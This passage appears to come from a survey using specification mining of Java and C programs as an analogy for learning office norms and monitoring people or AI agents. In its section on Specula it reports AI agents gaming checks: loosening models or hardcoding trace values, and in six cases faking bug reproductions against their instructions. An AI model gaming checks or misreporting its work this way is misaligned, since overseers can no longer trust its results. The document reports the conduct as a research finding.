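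*Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) found that, with large test suites, an average of 90 percent of the inferred assertions were correct, with a range of 40 to 100 percent. The average is close to Nimmer and Ernst's figure, but the range matters more to someone with a new program, who has no list of correct answers and cannot easily tell whether their own results are closer to 40 or 100 percent correct.

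Polikarpova and colleagues also state that about a third of the generated clauses were incorrect or irrelevant. If about 10 percent were incorrect, then nearly a quarter were true but irrelevant. This estimate is rough, because the two figures may cover different test suites or average over the classes differently, but it suggests that irrelevant clauses were more common than incorrect ones.

### Situations that never came up

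Daikon's output depends on which situations the runs include. Ernst and colleagues (2007) illustrate this with a stack, a data structure in which a program adds and removes items at one end. Daikon reported that items on the stack are never null (a special value meaning "no object"). The stack does allow nulls, but the tests had never put one on it.

Two studies ran Daikon on the same stack and got very different results. Nimmer and Ernst extended the stack's test suite, and ESC/Java verified all 25 properties that they counted. Staats and colleagues generated 1,000 random tests, and only 65 percent of the resulting 85 properties were correct. The two groups also selected and judged the properties differently, so the tests do not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison shows that an accuracy figure for Daikon means little without a description of the runs that produced it.

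Programmers can measure how much of a program their tests exercise, such as the share of instructions or branches that run at least once. Chircop, Colombo and Micallef (2017) turned to such measures after their first attempts to infer specifications with Daikon gave unsatisfactory results. They found that coverage of instructions, branches and methods correlated with high recall. Tests that cover all the code can still miss an important case. Nimmer and Ernst wrote a test suite for Java's `Vector` class that they describe as covering all of its code. Daikon reported that the elements were never null when the program converted a vector to text, so they checked the null case and found that the conversion failed because of an error in Java's own library.

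The kind of test also affected the quality of the invariants. Nimmer and Ernst got good invariants from tests of whole systems, which use each component roughly as it would be used in practice. Tests of single components gave poor ones because they concentrate on boundary cases and make only a few calls, so they produce few values, and those values are unusual. Purely random inputs can leave parts of a program almost untested, as Ernst and colleagues found with the C program mentioned above, which replaces text that matches a pattern. Random characters rarely form a valid pattern, so the code that interprets patterns hardly ran.

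For norms, the equivalent of a system test is a record of ordinary life. Such a record is likely to provide plenty of evidence about ordinary situations but little about the emergencies and temptations in which breaking a norm does the most harm. There is also no equivalent of code coverage, because nobody has a complete list of the situations where an office's norms apply.

A situation can come up and still leave no evidence if the trace omits the relevant quantity. Ernst and colleagues examined 424 student programs that divide pizza fairly among a group, and chose eight relevant properties from those inferred for the programs with perfect grades. No single program showed more than six of them. The main reason was that some programs calculated an important number while printing it and never stored it in a variable, so Daikon had no record of it even though the programs followed the rule.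 Similarly, if people ask for permission to take milk by text message, a kitchen camera won't record the evidence for a rule against taking it without permission.

### True but irrelevant, or true but unintended

Better tests do not remove all the useless properties. If `temp` holds the current temperature and `time` holds the number of seconds since 1970, then `temp < time` will hold in any realistic test, but it doesn't help a programmer. In the C program, Daikon also reported that one variable never leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 13. Ernst and colleagues call an invariant relevant if it helps a programmer with a task. Since this depends on the task and on what the programmer already understands, they consider perfect relevance unattainable even with ideal tests.

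Daikon can avoid comparisons such as `temp < time` by using information about which variables the program relates to each other. Human behavior has no source code, so a norm learner would need another way to decide which combinations to consider. Expanding the set of candidates makes the problem worse. *Fuzzing Class Specifications* (2022) describes SpecFuzzer, which generates candidate properties at random from a grammar instead of relying on a fixed list. It can express more properties this way, but so many candidates can remain after testing that SpecFuzzer has to group similar ones and rank them before a developer sees them.

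In these studies, a property counted as correct if it was true of the program as written. Nimmer and Ernst state that no checker can assess how well a specification reflects what the programmer intended. In their own results, for example, ESC/Java verified that no item in the stack is null. This is not a requirement of the stack, and Ernst and colleagues later attributed the property to the tests. ESC/Java checks each part of a program on the assumption that the other parts respect their specifications, so it could presumably accept the property because Daikon had also inferred that nobody may add a null, which is not a requirement either.

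Bugs can distort the inferred properties too. Two programmers used Daikon's output while adding a feature to the C program, which had no comments or documentation. They expected one position marker always to be smaller than another, but Daikon reported only that it was smaller or equal. They searched the trace for the cases of equality and found that the program had run past the end of a 100-element array when a pattern was too long. None of the 5,542 existing tests had revealed this error. Daikon had inferred a property that was true of the buggy program but weaker than the intended rule. The researchers removed the faulty runs and inferred the properties again, which was possible only because the programmers had an expectation to compare with the output.

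In the kitchen example, the milk rule failed in later visits, so it was false even as a description. The bottle and refrigerator rules held in all 120 visits and would both count as correct by the standard of these studies, but only the bottle rule is a norm.

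## Ordering rules mined from Java programs and their false alarms

Daikon's properties concern variables at a single point in a program, but programmers also break many rules about the order of events. A program that locks a shared file must later unlock it, or other programs may wait for the file forever. Some tools look for such rules in traces of function calls, and several can find a rule even when some traces break it, as a norm learner would have to. Researchers have used both mined and handwritten ordering rules to monitor 200 software projects, and asked the programmers whether the violations were bugs.

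### Learning from common behavior

Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002), in *Mining Specifications*, started from the observation that "common behavior is often correct behavior". A working program has usually passed some tests, so most of its runs should use a library correctly even if a few don't. Their example is a server that communicates through sockets, which are endpoints of network connections. The server creates a socket, prepares it, accepts connections, reads and writes data, and closes the socket. On one rare path, a bug makes it stop without closing the socket. A miner that receives mostly ordinary runs can still learn that a program must close its sockets, and a checking tool can then use this rule to find the bug.

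The miner first records each function call with its arguments and result. It links calls that produce a value to later calls that use it, and extracts small groups of linked calls so that calls about one connection don't get mixed up with calls about another. An expert has to specify which arguments matter for this. The miner then replaces particular values with standard names, so that a sequence about socket 7 looks the same as one about socket 10. A learning program turns these sequences into an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows that each stand for a call. Every path from the start to the end is a permitted order of calls. Finally, the miner estimates how likely a sequence is to follow each arrow and deletes the unlikely arrows.

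The deletion step treats rare behavior as wrong or irrelevant. In the office kitchen, it could delete the path where a visitor leaves a dirty cup behind, because only two of the 20 visits followed it. It would also delete an acceptable but unusual path, such as taking the cup home to wash.

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can learn every automaton of this kind from correct examples alone. Any finite set of examples that fits a general rule also fits a narrower rule that permits only those examples. Ammons and colleagues therefore used a learner that offers no guarantee but produced compact results in practice.

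The researchers tested the miner on programs for X11, a system that displays windows on Unix computers. According to the X11 manual, a program that claims ownership of the user's selected text must pass along the time of the event that prompted the claim. The miner did not find this rule when given traces from all the programs, because several programs broke it. An expert then went through 16 programs one at a time, comparing each with the rule mined so far and deciding whether the program or the rule was wrong.

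The final rule closely matched the manual, but the provisional versions had rejected 11 programs, only two of which had bugs. Of the nine false alarms, three came from programs that used the selection mechanism harmlessly for a different purpose, and six occurred because the rule was still too narrow. The method needed the expert's judgments to work, which is a problem for norm learning if the system is supposed to find out what people consider wrong without asking them about each case.

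### Pairs of events in imperfect traces

*Perracotta* (Yang, Evans and colleagues, 2006) presents a tool of the same name that looks for pairs of events that strictly alternate, such as locking and unlocking, rather than learning whole automata. To allow for exceptions, the tool ignores all other events and cuts the trace into pieces, each with one or more occurrences of the first event followed by the second. The satisfaction rate is the share of pieces that contain each event exactly once. If a program locks and unlocks a file 19 times and then locks it three times without unlocking it, 19 of the 20 pieces are correct and the rate is 0.95. In their two large experiments, Yang and colleagues kept pairs with a rate of at least 0.90. The cup rule would just meet this threshold, at exactly 0.90, if each of the 20 visits counts as one piece.

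A trace can also look wrong because it lacks information. Suppose a program acquires lock 1, then lock 2, and releases lock 2, then lock 1. It handles both locks properly, but a trace that doesn't identify the locks shows two acquisitions followed by two releases. Perracotta can separate the events by lock if the trace records the lock for each event. A kitchen camera that can't tell cups apart would cause the same problem when two people use the kitchen at once.

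In the first large experiment, Perracotta inferred 490 rules from a trace of JBoss, a Java program that runs web applications. The trace contained 2.5 million events of 91 types. For core components of Windows, Perracotta inferred 7,611 rules from 5.8 million events. Yang and colleagues estimated that only about 1 percent of the Windows rules were interesting. They discarded rules in which the first function leads to a call of the second, because the program's structure already explains that order. They also favored rules whose functions have similar names, such as `ExAcquireFastMutex` and `ExReleaseFastMutex`. These filters left 142 rules, of which they judged 56 useful. When they checked ten of the inferred rules with another tool, they found a serious bug in the Windows file system that could freeze the computer, and Microsoft fixed it.

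The researchers themselves judged which rules were useful, and they could not check all 7,611 rules to see what the filters had discarded. They did compare the results with the 16 rules in Microsoft's own tool for checking device drivers. Perracotta had inferred four of these. It missed seven because the relevant events never occurred in the traces and five because its template could not express them. A norm learner could not easily copy the filters, because human actions don't call one another as functions do and have only the names that researchers give them.

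### Support and confidence

Other tools let the user choose the form of the rule. *General LTL Specification Mining* (Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh, 2015) presented Texada, which accepts any formula of linear temporal logic with blanks for the events. It fills the blanks with every combination of events from the traces and reports the formulas that hold. In the paper's introductory example, Texada receives four short login traces and the template `G(x -> XF y)`, which means that whenever x occurs, y occurs at some later step. The traces contain four types of event, so there are 12 ways to fill in the template. Only the rule that authorization always follows a guest login holds in all four traces.

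That rule rests on two guest logins. To show how much evidence a rule has, Lemieux and Beschastnikh (2015), in *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, define three quantities:

- Support potential is the number of points in the traces at which the rule could fail.
- Support is the number of those points at which it does not fail.
- Confidence is support divided by support potential.

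For the login rule, both support and support potential are 2, so confidence is 1. If each kitchen visitor uses one cup, the cup rule has a support potential of 20, a support of 18 and a confidence of 0.9. Texada requires a confidence of 1 by default. So it would report the login rule, with its two cases, and omit the cup rule unless the user lowered the threshold.

A rule with high confidence can also be trivial. Everyone who enters the kitchen eventually leaves, so the rule "whoever pours milk later leaves the kitchen" has a confidence of 1, as does the same rule about any other action in the kitchen. Confidence measures how often the second event follows the first, but not whether the first makes the second more likely.

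A rule that holds in every trace can still be an accident of how the program was run. Lemieux and Beschastnikh ran Texada on 87 traces of a stack program that comes with Daikon. Texada found that in every trace a call to remove an item came before any call to add one, the reverse of the order we would expect. This rule reflects how somebody used the stack in these runs and would be a poor one for other programs. The researchers note that Texada was useful in their examples because they knew which correct rules they were looking for, and that in general correct and incorrect rules may be hard to tell apart.

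### More candidates than rules

False rules accumulate because there are many more possible orderings than real requirements. Suppose a trace has 50 types of event. The first event in an ordering rule can be any of the 50 and the second any of the other 49, which gives

`50 * 49 = 2,450`

ordered pairs. Suppose 10 of these are real rules and the miner finds them all, while 1 percent of the other 2,440 pairs hold by coincidence. The miner then reports about 24 false rules along with the 10 real ones, for a precision of 10/34.4, or about 29 percent. Recall is perfect, and the test rejects 99 percent of the false candidates, yet most of the reported rules are wrong.

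With 100 types of event there are 9,900 ordered pairs, and a 1 percent rate of coincidence produces about 99 false rules. Even if the number of real rules doubles to 20, precision falls to about 17 percent. Rules about three different events produce more false alarms, because 50 types of event give 117,600 ordered triples, and 1 percent of those is 1,176. To reach a precision of 90 percent in the original example, the rate of coincidence would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent, which would leave about one false rule.

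The assumed 1 percent may be too low. The 91 event types in the JBoss trace form 8,190 ordered pairs, and Perracotta reported 490 of them, or 6 percent. Some of the 490 were useful, and many others probably reflected how the program works rather than chance. More traces would eliminate chance patterns but not orderings that the program produces every time.

### Monitoring 200 projects

While the calculation concerns how many rules are false, Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016), in *How Good Are the Specs?*, studied how many false alarms are caused by rules about Java's standard library. Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues (2019) extended the work in *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*. The rules included 182 that other researchers had written by hand from statements in the library's documentation about what programmers must or should do, and 17 that a tool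 by Pradel and Gross had mined from large traces.

Legunsen and colleagues chose 200 open-source projects, starting from a list of the most popular Java projects on GitHub. They monitored the projects' 18,065 handwritten test methods for violations and also automatically generated about 2.1 million tests for the handwritten rules. All the projects' own tests passed, so any errors found by monitoring them were ones the tests had not revealed. The researchers counted repeated violations of a rule at the same line of a project as one violation.

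At least two people inspected most violations. Each of the first two reviewers spent between 4 and 54 minutes on a violation, and the whole process, including the bug reports, took an estimated 1,200 hours.

| | Handwritten rules | Mined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| Violations caused by real bugs | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 | 186 |
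| Too hard to classify | 12 | 10 |
| False-alarm rate, excluding hard cases | 82.81% | 97.89% |
| Rules that revealed a bug | 11 | 3 |

The 114 violations classified as real came from 97 bugs. Programmers had already fixed two of these in newer versions. Legunsen and colleagues reported the other 95, and by the time of the extended article the programmers had accepted 76 and rejected three. In TestNG, a widely used testing tool, for example, the monitor exposed code that looped through a shared list without locking it. The mined rules revealed only one bug that the handwritten rules had not, in a program that removed the first item from a list without checking whether the list was empty.

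Three years later, the researchers monitored 18 larger and better-maintained projects with 161 of the handwritten rules. About 86 percent of the violations were false alarms.

### Why the alarms were false

Many rules left out conditions under which breaking them is fine. A common example in monitoring research involves an iterator, which returns the items of a collection one by one. The rule requires a program to check that another item exists before requesting it. But a program that has just checked that the list isn't empty can safely request the first item without this second check. Of the 154 violations of this rule that the reviewers could classify, 150 were false alarms. A kitchen rule that people must look into the water tank before starting the coffee machine would have the same defect, because someone who has just filled the tank has no reason to look.

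Some rules prohibited too much. One prohibited any change to a table while a program was going through it, although changing the values of existing entries is safe and only adding or removing entries causes trouble. All nine violations of this rule were false alarms. A developer of the monitoring software explained that rule writers can either put more effort into making a rule exact or write a simple one and sort out the false alarms by hand.

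Other rules caught real but harmless misuse. Two of them flagged programs for closing a data stream when closing it had no effect, for example because it was already closed. These rules produced about a fifth of the false alarms from handwritten rules. Legunsen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have classified such cases as signs of poor code, so a stricter reviewer would have counted fewer false alarms.

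The mined rules had these faults and others that came from the traces. One rule forbade checking twice in a row whether another item exists, although doing so is harmless. Another wrongly forbade two removals in a row. Legunsen and colleagues describe overfitting to the observed projects as a general problem with mining.

### What the rates measure

The 97.89 percent figure for mined rules is a share of violations, not of rules, so a single rule that programs often break can dominate it. The iterator rule alone accounts for 28 percent of the false alarms from handwritten rules. Repetition also affects the count of real bugs. Forty of the 110 real violations occurred in one project, mostly in test code that used similar logic in many places. Legunsen and colleagues note that the project's count would have been four if the programmers had moved this logic into one shared function.

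The study also provides little evidence about specification mining in general. Its 17 mined rules all came from one tool. Legunsen and colleagues selected them from 223 rules, discarding those that were too large to understand, concerned parts of the library that few projects used, or imposed an order on unrelated calls. Seven earlier papers on mining reported false-alarm rates from 0 to 73.9 percent, although most of them did not ask programmers to confirm the bugs. The result for these 17 rules is still bad, and it might have been worse without the initial selection.

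People wrote the handwritten rules from official documentation, yet more than four out of five classified violations of them were false alarms, so inference is only part of the problem. The mined rules were still clearly worse on the inspected violations, with about 47 false alarms for every real violation, compared with about five for the handwritten rules.

This comparison may understate the false alarm rate of handwritten rules, because Legunsen and colleagues did not inspect the violations of 21 handwritten rules that they considered broken or unlikely to reveal real bugs. Those rules produced more than 4,600 violations. If all of them were false alarms, the rate for handwritten rules would also be about 98 percent.

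Some of the bugs are debatable too. One project's programmers accepted a change with the comment, "While I'm not convinced it is necessary, this will cause no harm." In the later study, programmers had accepted 13 proposed changes and rejected 16 by publication. Fifteen of the rejections came from a single project, where at least two programmers liked the idea but thought the changes would complicate their code. People who share a rule may likewise disagree about whether breaking it matters in a particular case.

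### A monitor for people or AI systems

A false-alarm rate depends on how often people break the rules as well as on the rules themselves. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 actions, catches every violation and wrongly reports 1 percent of the acceptable actions. If 100 actions are violations, it also reports 99 acceptable ones, so about half of its reports are false alarms. If only two are violations, it reports about 100 acceptable actions, and 98 percent of its reports are false alarms. Serious misconduct is rare in most workplaces, and developers hope it will be rare among AI agents, so a monitor would need very exact rules to avoid a false-alarm rate like the one for mined Java rules.

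The rates in the Java study illustrate the burden that false alarms could place on reviewers, though they can't predict how rules about conduct would perform. Suppose a company monitors its employees or its AI agents and receives 1,000 reports a month. About 172 reports would concern real violations at the rate for handwritten rules, and about 21 at the rate for mined rules. Even at four minutes per report, one reviewer would need about 67 hours to go through them all. Reviewers who find that about 98 of every 100 reports are mistaken may also start to dismiss the correct ones.

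Automatic enforcement would be worse. If the company penalized every reported employee and the false alarm rate matched that of the mined rules, about 979 of 1,000 penalties would be undeserved, and other employees might infer false norms from them. An AI agent that treated the same rules as constraints would avoid the reported violations, but nearly all of the actions it refused to take would be harmless. Neither use would be reasonable unless someone had first tested the rules, for example by deliberately breaking them to see whether anything went wrong.

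A high false-alarm rate can be tolerable if a person checks each report and a missed violation would do great harm. Checking forty-seven false alarms is worthwhile if it prevents one disaster, provided that the monitor catches the violation that would cause it. The Java study doesn't show how likely that is, because it counted the false alarms among reported violations but not the bugs that the rules missed.

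## Testing a mined rule: deliberate violations, bad examples and new data

If a program makes two calls in the same order on every run, more traces will never show whether the order matters. Gabel and Su (2012), in *Testing Mined Specifications*, proposed changing the program so that it breaks the rule, then checking whether it still works. They define a true specification as one "necessary for correctness". On this definition, a rule is false if a program can break it and still work correctly, even if the original program always followed it.

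### Breaking a rule on purpose

In one of Gabel and Su's examples, a Java program always calls `reset` on a compiler test before it calls `execute`. When they moved the `reset` call to after `execute`, the program soon crashed, because `reset` prepares something that `execute` needs. The crash supports the rule that `reset` must come first. In another example, a program records whether a file is an archive and then whether it is a symbolic link. All the tests passed when they swapped the two calls, so the order was just a habit and the rule requiring it is false.

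Their tool automates the experiment. It first runs the tests on the unchanged program to check that they reach the calls in question, since otherwise the tests would pass whatever the order. It then looks for the smallest change that breaks the rule, which means delaying one call by as few other calls as possible. A cruder change, such as deleting both calls everywhere, would disrupt much else, so a crash would not show that the order mattered. To delay a call, the tool stores it with its arguments and runs it later. If the program needs the result before then, the tool supplies a value of the right type, usually from a nearby variable. Finally, it runs the tests again.

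For their case study, Gabel and Su used ten Java programs from a standard benchmark collection. They switched off their miner's usual filters so it reported every pair of calls that seemed to follow a fixed order. This produced 7,848 rules.

| Result of the experiment | Rules | Share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program broke the rule and passed its tests | 4,303 | 54.8% | Probably false |
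| The tool found no way to break the rule | 963 | 12.3% | Treated as unimportant |
| The program crashed before it could break the rule | 1,845 | 23.5% | Treated as false, with less confidence |
| The program crashed during one of the two calls | 261 | 3.3% | Probably true |
| The program finished but failed its tests | 476 | 6.1% | Probably true |

Only 737 rules, or 9.4 percent, survived. A program could break nearly two thirds of these without crashing at either call. In the search library Lucene, for example, saving changes to an index after closing it corrupts the index but produces no error message. The experiment also refuted many rules about very frequent calls, so call frequency would not have been a good substitute for the experiment.

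### Where the experiment can go wrong

The tool failed to break 2,808 of the rules, more than a third of the total. Some of these are clearly uninteresting, such as rules in which one function calls the other. Perracotta also filters those out. Gabel and Su are less sure about the 1,845 cases in which the program crashed too early, and they expect a human programmer could have run a successful experiment on some of them. Of the 5,040 rules the tool did break, about 15 percent survived.

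The tool can also refute a real rule if breaking it does damage that the program's tests don't check for. Gabel and Su examined 25 of the 4,303 refuted rules by hand and found no mistakes. This is encouraging, but if 11 percent of the refutations were wrong, a random sample of 25 would still contain no mistakes about 5 percent of the time. At that error rate, the tool would have discarded about 470 real rules while keeping 737.

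The tool can also make the opposite mistake and accept too broad a rule, which happens when a program contains no cases where the rule is unnecessary. For example, a programmer might always check the size of a list before fetching an item from it. If every list in the project could be empty, skipping the check will cause failures and the tool will accept the rule, even though it is wrong for programs whose lists always contain something. The iterator rule that caused so many false alarms in the study of 200 Java projects has the same flaw. A deliberate violation shows that a rule matters in the situations the tests cover, but someone still has to decide how far to generalize it.

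### Reliable sources, counterexamples and labeled failures

Another remedy is to add information about code quality. Le Goues and Weimer (2009), in *Specification Mining With Few False Positives*, report that 90 to 99 percent of the rules from earlier miners were false, which they blame on giving equal weight to everything a program does. Their miner gives less weight, for example, to code that programmers have copied, seldom test or keep changing. On more than 800,000 lines of code, its rules located 740 violations, compared with 426 for earlier miners. A follow-up, *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining* (2012), reports that 63 percent of the inferred rules were false when the miner balanced precision and recall, and 3 percent when it aimed for precision alone.

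A norm learner could similarly give more weight to people with a reputation for good conduct. In the office kitchen, this might let it keep the cup rule by giving less weight to the two visitors who left dirty cups. It would still learn pouring coffee before milk as a rule, because considerate people do that too.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Feedback-Driven Dynamic Invariant Discovery*, extended Daikon with a search for counterexamples. Their tool, iDiscovery, turns each inferred property into a check inside the program. It uses symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and solves for values that would make the check fail. Daikon receives these values as new tests, and the cycle repeats until the properties stop changing. For a program that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes, Daikon inferred from six tests, with pedal positions from 0 to 5, that the position is never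 negative and always below 100. The search tried -1000, 100 and 101, which eliminated three of the six inferred properties. In one version of a program that helps aircraft avoid collisions, the search eliminated 148 of 207 properties.

But a brake pedal probably can't have a position of -1000, so a programmer might well want to keep "never negative" as a requirement on whatever part of the system reports the position. The search shows that the code can run with a negative number, but not whether it should ever receive one. Similarly, paying someone to climb on the refrigerator would refute the claim that nobody does it, but wouldn't show whether climbing on it is wrong.

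Labeled failures, unlike such counterexamples, come with a judgment that the behavior was bad. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) describes a miner that takes good and bad traces and looks for a formula that every good trace satisfies and every bad trace violates. The formulas are in GR(1) form, short for generalized reactivity of rank 1: if the environment meets certain assumptions, the system must meet certain guarantees. A bad trace therefore has to meet all the assumptions and still break a guarantee. This form would suit the cup rule, with running water as an assumption and washing the cup as a guarantee.

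With 20 good and 20 bad traces per problem and a three-minute limit, the miner found a formula for all 60 problems whose original specifications had this form, and for 38 of 60 others. Each formula only had to separate the good traces from the bad ones, which is easier than recovering the original specification. Kouteili and colleagues generated the traces from specifications they already had, so they knew which traces were bad. Someone trying to discover unknown rules needs another way to identify the bad traces.

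Suppose a colleague labels the two kitchen visits that ended with a dirty cup as bad. The cup rule separates them from the other 18. The rules about milk and the refrigerator hold in all 20 visits, so the labels give no evidence for them. But the labels give no evidence for the bottle rule either, because nobody broke it. Irrelevant details can also separate the visits by chance. If a detail such as a red sweater occurs in exactly two of the 20 visits at random, the chance that they are the two bad ones is 1 in 190. A miner that considers 1,000 such details would find about five that match the labels perfectly.

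### Shuffled events and new data

Negative examples don't help decide whether a rule depends on time. Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2026) study this in *Mine Locally, Verify Globally*, using internet packets recorded at 21 receivers. Their rules require one kind of packet to come within a few seconds before another, called the target. They score a rule by its coverage, the share of target packets that have such a predecessor.

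One of their tests, which they credit to earlier work by Sinha and others, shuffles the packets by assigning them at random to the recorded times. Each packet keeps its own features, but the original order is lost. If coverage changes a lot, the rule is sensitive to order. A rule whose coverage stays the same may still depend on time.

One rule had coverage of about 99 percent, and shuffling changed it by only 0.31 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero. When Kekatos and colleagues removed the time window and required both conditions to hold in a single packet, coverage fell by 78 percentage points. Coverage depended on the window, but shuffling had little effect because so many packets met the first condition that almost any order put one within four seconds of the target. Removing the window made no difference to another rule, because that rule described two features of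 the same packet.

In the kitchen, shuffling the order of coffee and milk within each visit would put coffee first about half the time. The chance of getting coffee first in all 20 visits is about one in a million, so the order is clearly not a coincidence, but it is still only a habit. The test can't evaluate the rules about the bottle and the refrigerator, because the record contains no such events to shuffle.

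Kekatos and colleagues also tested their decisions to keep or drop a time window on new data. Decisions based on pooled data from several receivers all held, both for other receivers and for the other half of the recording period. Decisions based on a single receiver did not, and at one receiver the effect of the window changed by as much as 28 points between the two halves. A norm learner should likewise test rules from one office on another, or at least on other people. This would expose the quirks of a particular group, but not a habit that most people share.

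### Models that agents loosen to fit the traces

AI agents can now write and repair specifications, which brings a different kind of overfitting. In *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents write a formal model of a program and the invariants it must satisfy. Specula replays traces of the real program in the model. If the model can't reproduce a trace, an agent repairs the model. The agents tend to do this by removing conditions, allowing extra steps or even hardcoding the values in a particular trace.

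Suppose the program is a group of servers that elect a leader. A model that lets a server vote for any candidate will reproduce every recorded election, but it also allows votes that the real program forbids. This model is too loose, unlike the milk rule in the kitchen, which was too strict. Comparing the model with the traces can't reveal this problem, because a model that forbids nothing matches every possible trace.

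Specula therefore replays the traces to check that the model allows what the program did, then uses a model checker to search the states the model can reach for any that violate an invariant. In one case, an agent repaired a model of the database Kudu by letting a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a certain message arrived. The traces then matched, but the model checker found that a delayed message could erase an entry that the servers had already committed. The correct repair overwrites entries only when they conflict.

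The second check depends on the invariants, which the agents also write. Specula requires the agents to support each invariant with evidence from the code, its documentation or its history, because programs sometimes depart from standard designs on purpose. For example, the database MongoDB can report an entry as committed before saving it to disk, so the usual invariant about durable storage would be wrong for it. Across 48 systems, Specula had to repair its model every time and revised invariants in 36.

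As a further check, agents must reproduce each suspected bug in the real program. About 48 percent of the suspected bugs were real, and about 49 percent led to corrections of the model or its invariants. Agents can cheat even at this step. When Cheng and colleagues used a weaker language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on five of the systems, 39 false bugs reached this stage. For six of them, the agent faked a reproduction by putting the program directly into an illegal state, which its instructions prohibited. The researchers saw no such cheating with Claude Opus 4.8.

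A norm learner trained to avoid false alarms could do so in a similar way, by adding an exception to the cup rule for each of the two offenders that specifies the exact minute they left the kitchen. The resulting rule fits all 20 visits and would excuse nobody else, but it wrongly treats two lapses as permitted. A broader exception, such as one for anybody in a hurry, would also fit, but the rule would then forbid very little. To detect such exceptions, the learner needs examples of conduct that the rule must forbid.

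### Checks written from documentation

Documentation is a source of rules independent of the traces. Zhang, Wang and Zhai's *SpecProbe* has a language model read a function's description and write a condition that should hold when the function finishes. The tool then inserts the condition into the program and runs the existing tests. On 1,134 Java functions, 43.0 percent of the conditions their small, specially trained model wrote in a single attempt both ran and agreed with the tests on a corrected version of the program. GPT-5.5, a much larger model, reached 71.7 percent.

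A condition can agree with the tests without being useful. Of the small model's conditions that agreed, about 5 percent were trivial, for example because they could never fail. The conditions that ran but disagreed were typically too strict. They often required a result to equal an exact value when the function guaranteed only something weaker.

The researchers also measured false alarms on 500 randomly chosen functions, leaving out any that a known bug fix had changed. The small model wrote one condition for each function. 287 conditions agreed with the tests, 119 failed to run and 94 raised an alarm. The researchers judged 84 of the 94 alarms (89 percent) spurious. Seven more came from ambiguous documentation, and only three revealed a clear inconsistency between the documentation and the code. A better model would probably do better, but the researchers did not repeat this test with GPT-5.5.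 They recommend using the tool on functions that a programmer already has some reason to examine.

SpecProbe can repair a condition that fails to run, but it doesn't change one that runs and disagrees with the program, because a language model could easily rewrite the condition to agree, which might hide a real bug. The same caution applies when an office's written policy conflicts with how people behave. The learner may have misread the policy, the policy may be obsolete, or people may be breaking it. Rewriting the rule to match the behavior would assume that people aren't breaking the policy.

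### Reactions in place of tests

Breaking an office norm to test it affects real people, whereas a programmer can break a rule in a copy of a program and then delete the copy. If a researcher takes a colleague's labeled bottle to see what happens, the colleague loses a drink and may trust people less afterward. Testing more important norms this way is worse, and nobody should ignore a fire alarm to find out whether people must respond to it. Repeated violations could also change the norm, if others conclude that it no longer applies.

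Staged violations can also be hard to interpret. In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to act like polite lodgers in their own families' homes. Many of the families were bewildered or angry, though no rule forbids being polite to one's parents. Their reactions showed that the students had violated an expectation, but not which expectation it was or whether it was a norm.

An observer can instead wait for violations to happen and treat a rebuke as a failed test. Experiments in simulated communities give learners sanctions of this kind. Silence, however, is much weaker evidence than a passed test. If colleagues object to one unwashed cup in four, there is a 42 percent chance that three violations in a row will all pass without comment, and the learner would need to see 11 to bring the chance of complete silence below 5 percent. These figures assume that the learner knows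 how often people object and that each reaction is independent. Colleagues may never object if the offender is the boss.

An apology can be evidence of a norm even when nobody objects. Someone who says "sorry, I'll wash it in a minute" treats the dirty cup as a fault, while people don't normally apologize for pouring the milk first. But people also apologize for accidents and minor inconveniences that break no norm, so a single apology is not conclusive.

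Excuses can also reveal exceptions. A colleague who explains that the water is off accepts the cup rule and adds a condition that the formula lacked. A program's failed test provides no such explanation. But people have a motive to invent excuses, so the learner should note whether others accept them.

Direct questions are the safest way to learn about rules that nobody breaks. A learner can ask whether it would be wrong to drink from the labeled bottle or to climb on the refrigerator. The answers may show whether people avoid an action because of a norm or because they have no interest in doing it. Questions about particular cases will probably work better than requests for a general rule, since people often agree on cases without being able to state the rule behind them. However, people may describe how they would like to behave, or give the answer they think the questioner wants.

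Gabel and Su's tool can use tests that programmers wrote, or it can record the original program's outputs and treat those as correct. With recorded outputs, the tool can't distinguish a requirement from a long-standing bug. People's reactions to a violation have the same limitation, because the people reacting belong to the community whose norms are being tested. Suppose an office expects its junior staff to wash everyone's cups, and one of them is rebuked for refusing. The rebuke is good evidence that the office has this norm, but no evidence that the norm is fair.

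## Rules learned from demonstrations of a task

A robot that learns from people often has to rely on demonstrations, with no record of people's objections and no chance to ask questions. Demonstrations are traces of people or programs doing a task properly. They contain few or no violations, so the robot must infer what is forbidden from what the demonstrators never do.

### Learning from good examples only

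Every set of demonstrations fits two useless rules, one that permits everything and one that permits only what the demonstrators did. In the office kitchen, a robot that learned the first rule might take the labeled bottle, while one that learned the second could not stir a cup for a second longer than any of the 20 visitors had. Useful rules lie between these extremes, and the demonstrations satisfy all of them too.

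Gold's 1967 theorem limits what can be learned from positive examples alone, and Ammons and colleagues had to work around it in their specification miner. A language here is a set of strings, which could equally be a set of permitted traces. The learner knows which class the correct language belongs to and sees members of that language one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every member eventually appears. It guesses a language after each example, and it succeeds if it eventually reaches the correct guess and never changes it again. Gold proved that if a class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one, no learner can succeed for every language in the class. The rules that linear temporal logic can express about finite traces of any length form such a class.

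The proof uses a teacher who misleads the learner with true examples. The teacher picks an infinite language and repeats one of its traces until the learner guesses the language that contains only that trace. A learner that can identify every finite language must do this eventually. The teacher then adds a second trace and repeats both until the learner guesses the language that contains just those two, and so on. Every example belongs to the infinite language, but the learner keeps changing its guess forever. If the learner instead guessed the infinite language early, and the correct language were a finite subset of it, no good example would ever contradict the guess. Examples labeled bad can rule out such a guess, and Gold showed that learners can identify much larger classes from examples labeled good or bad.

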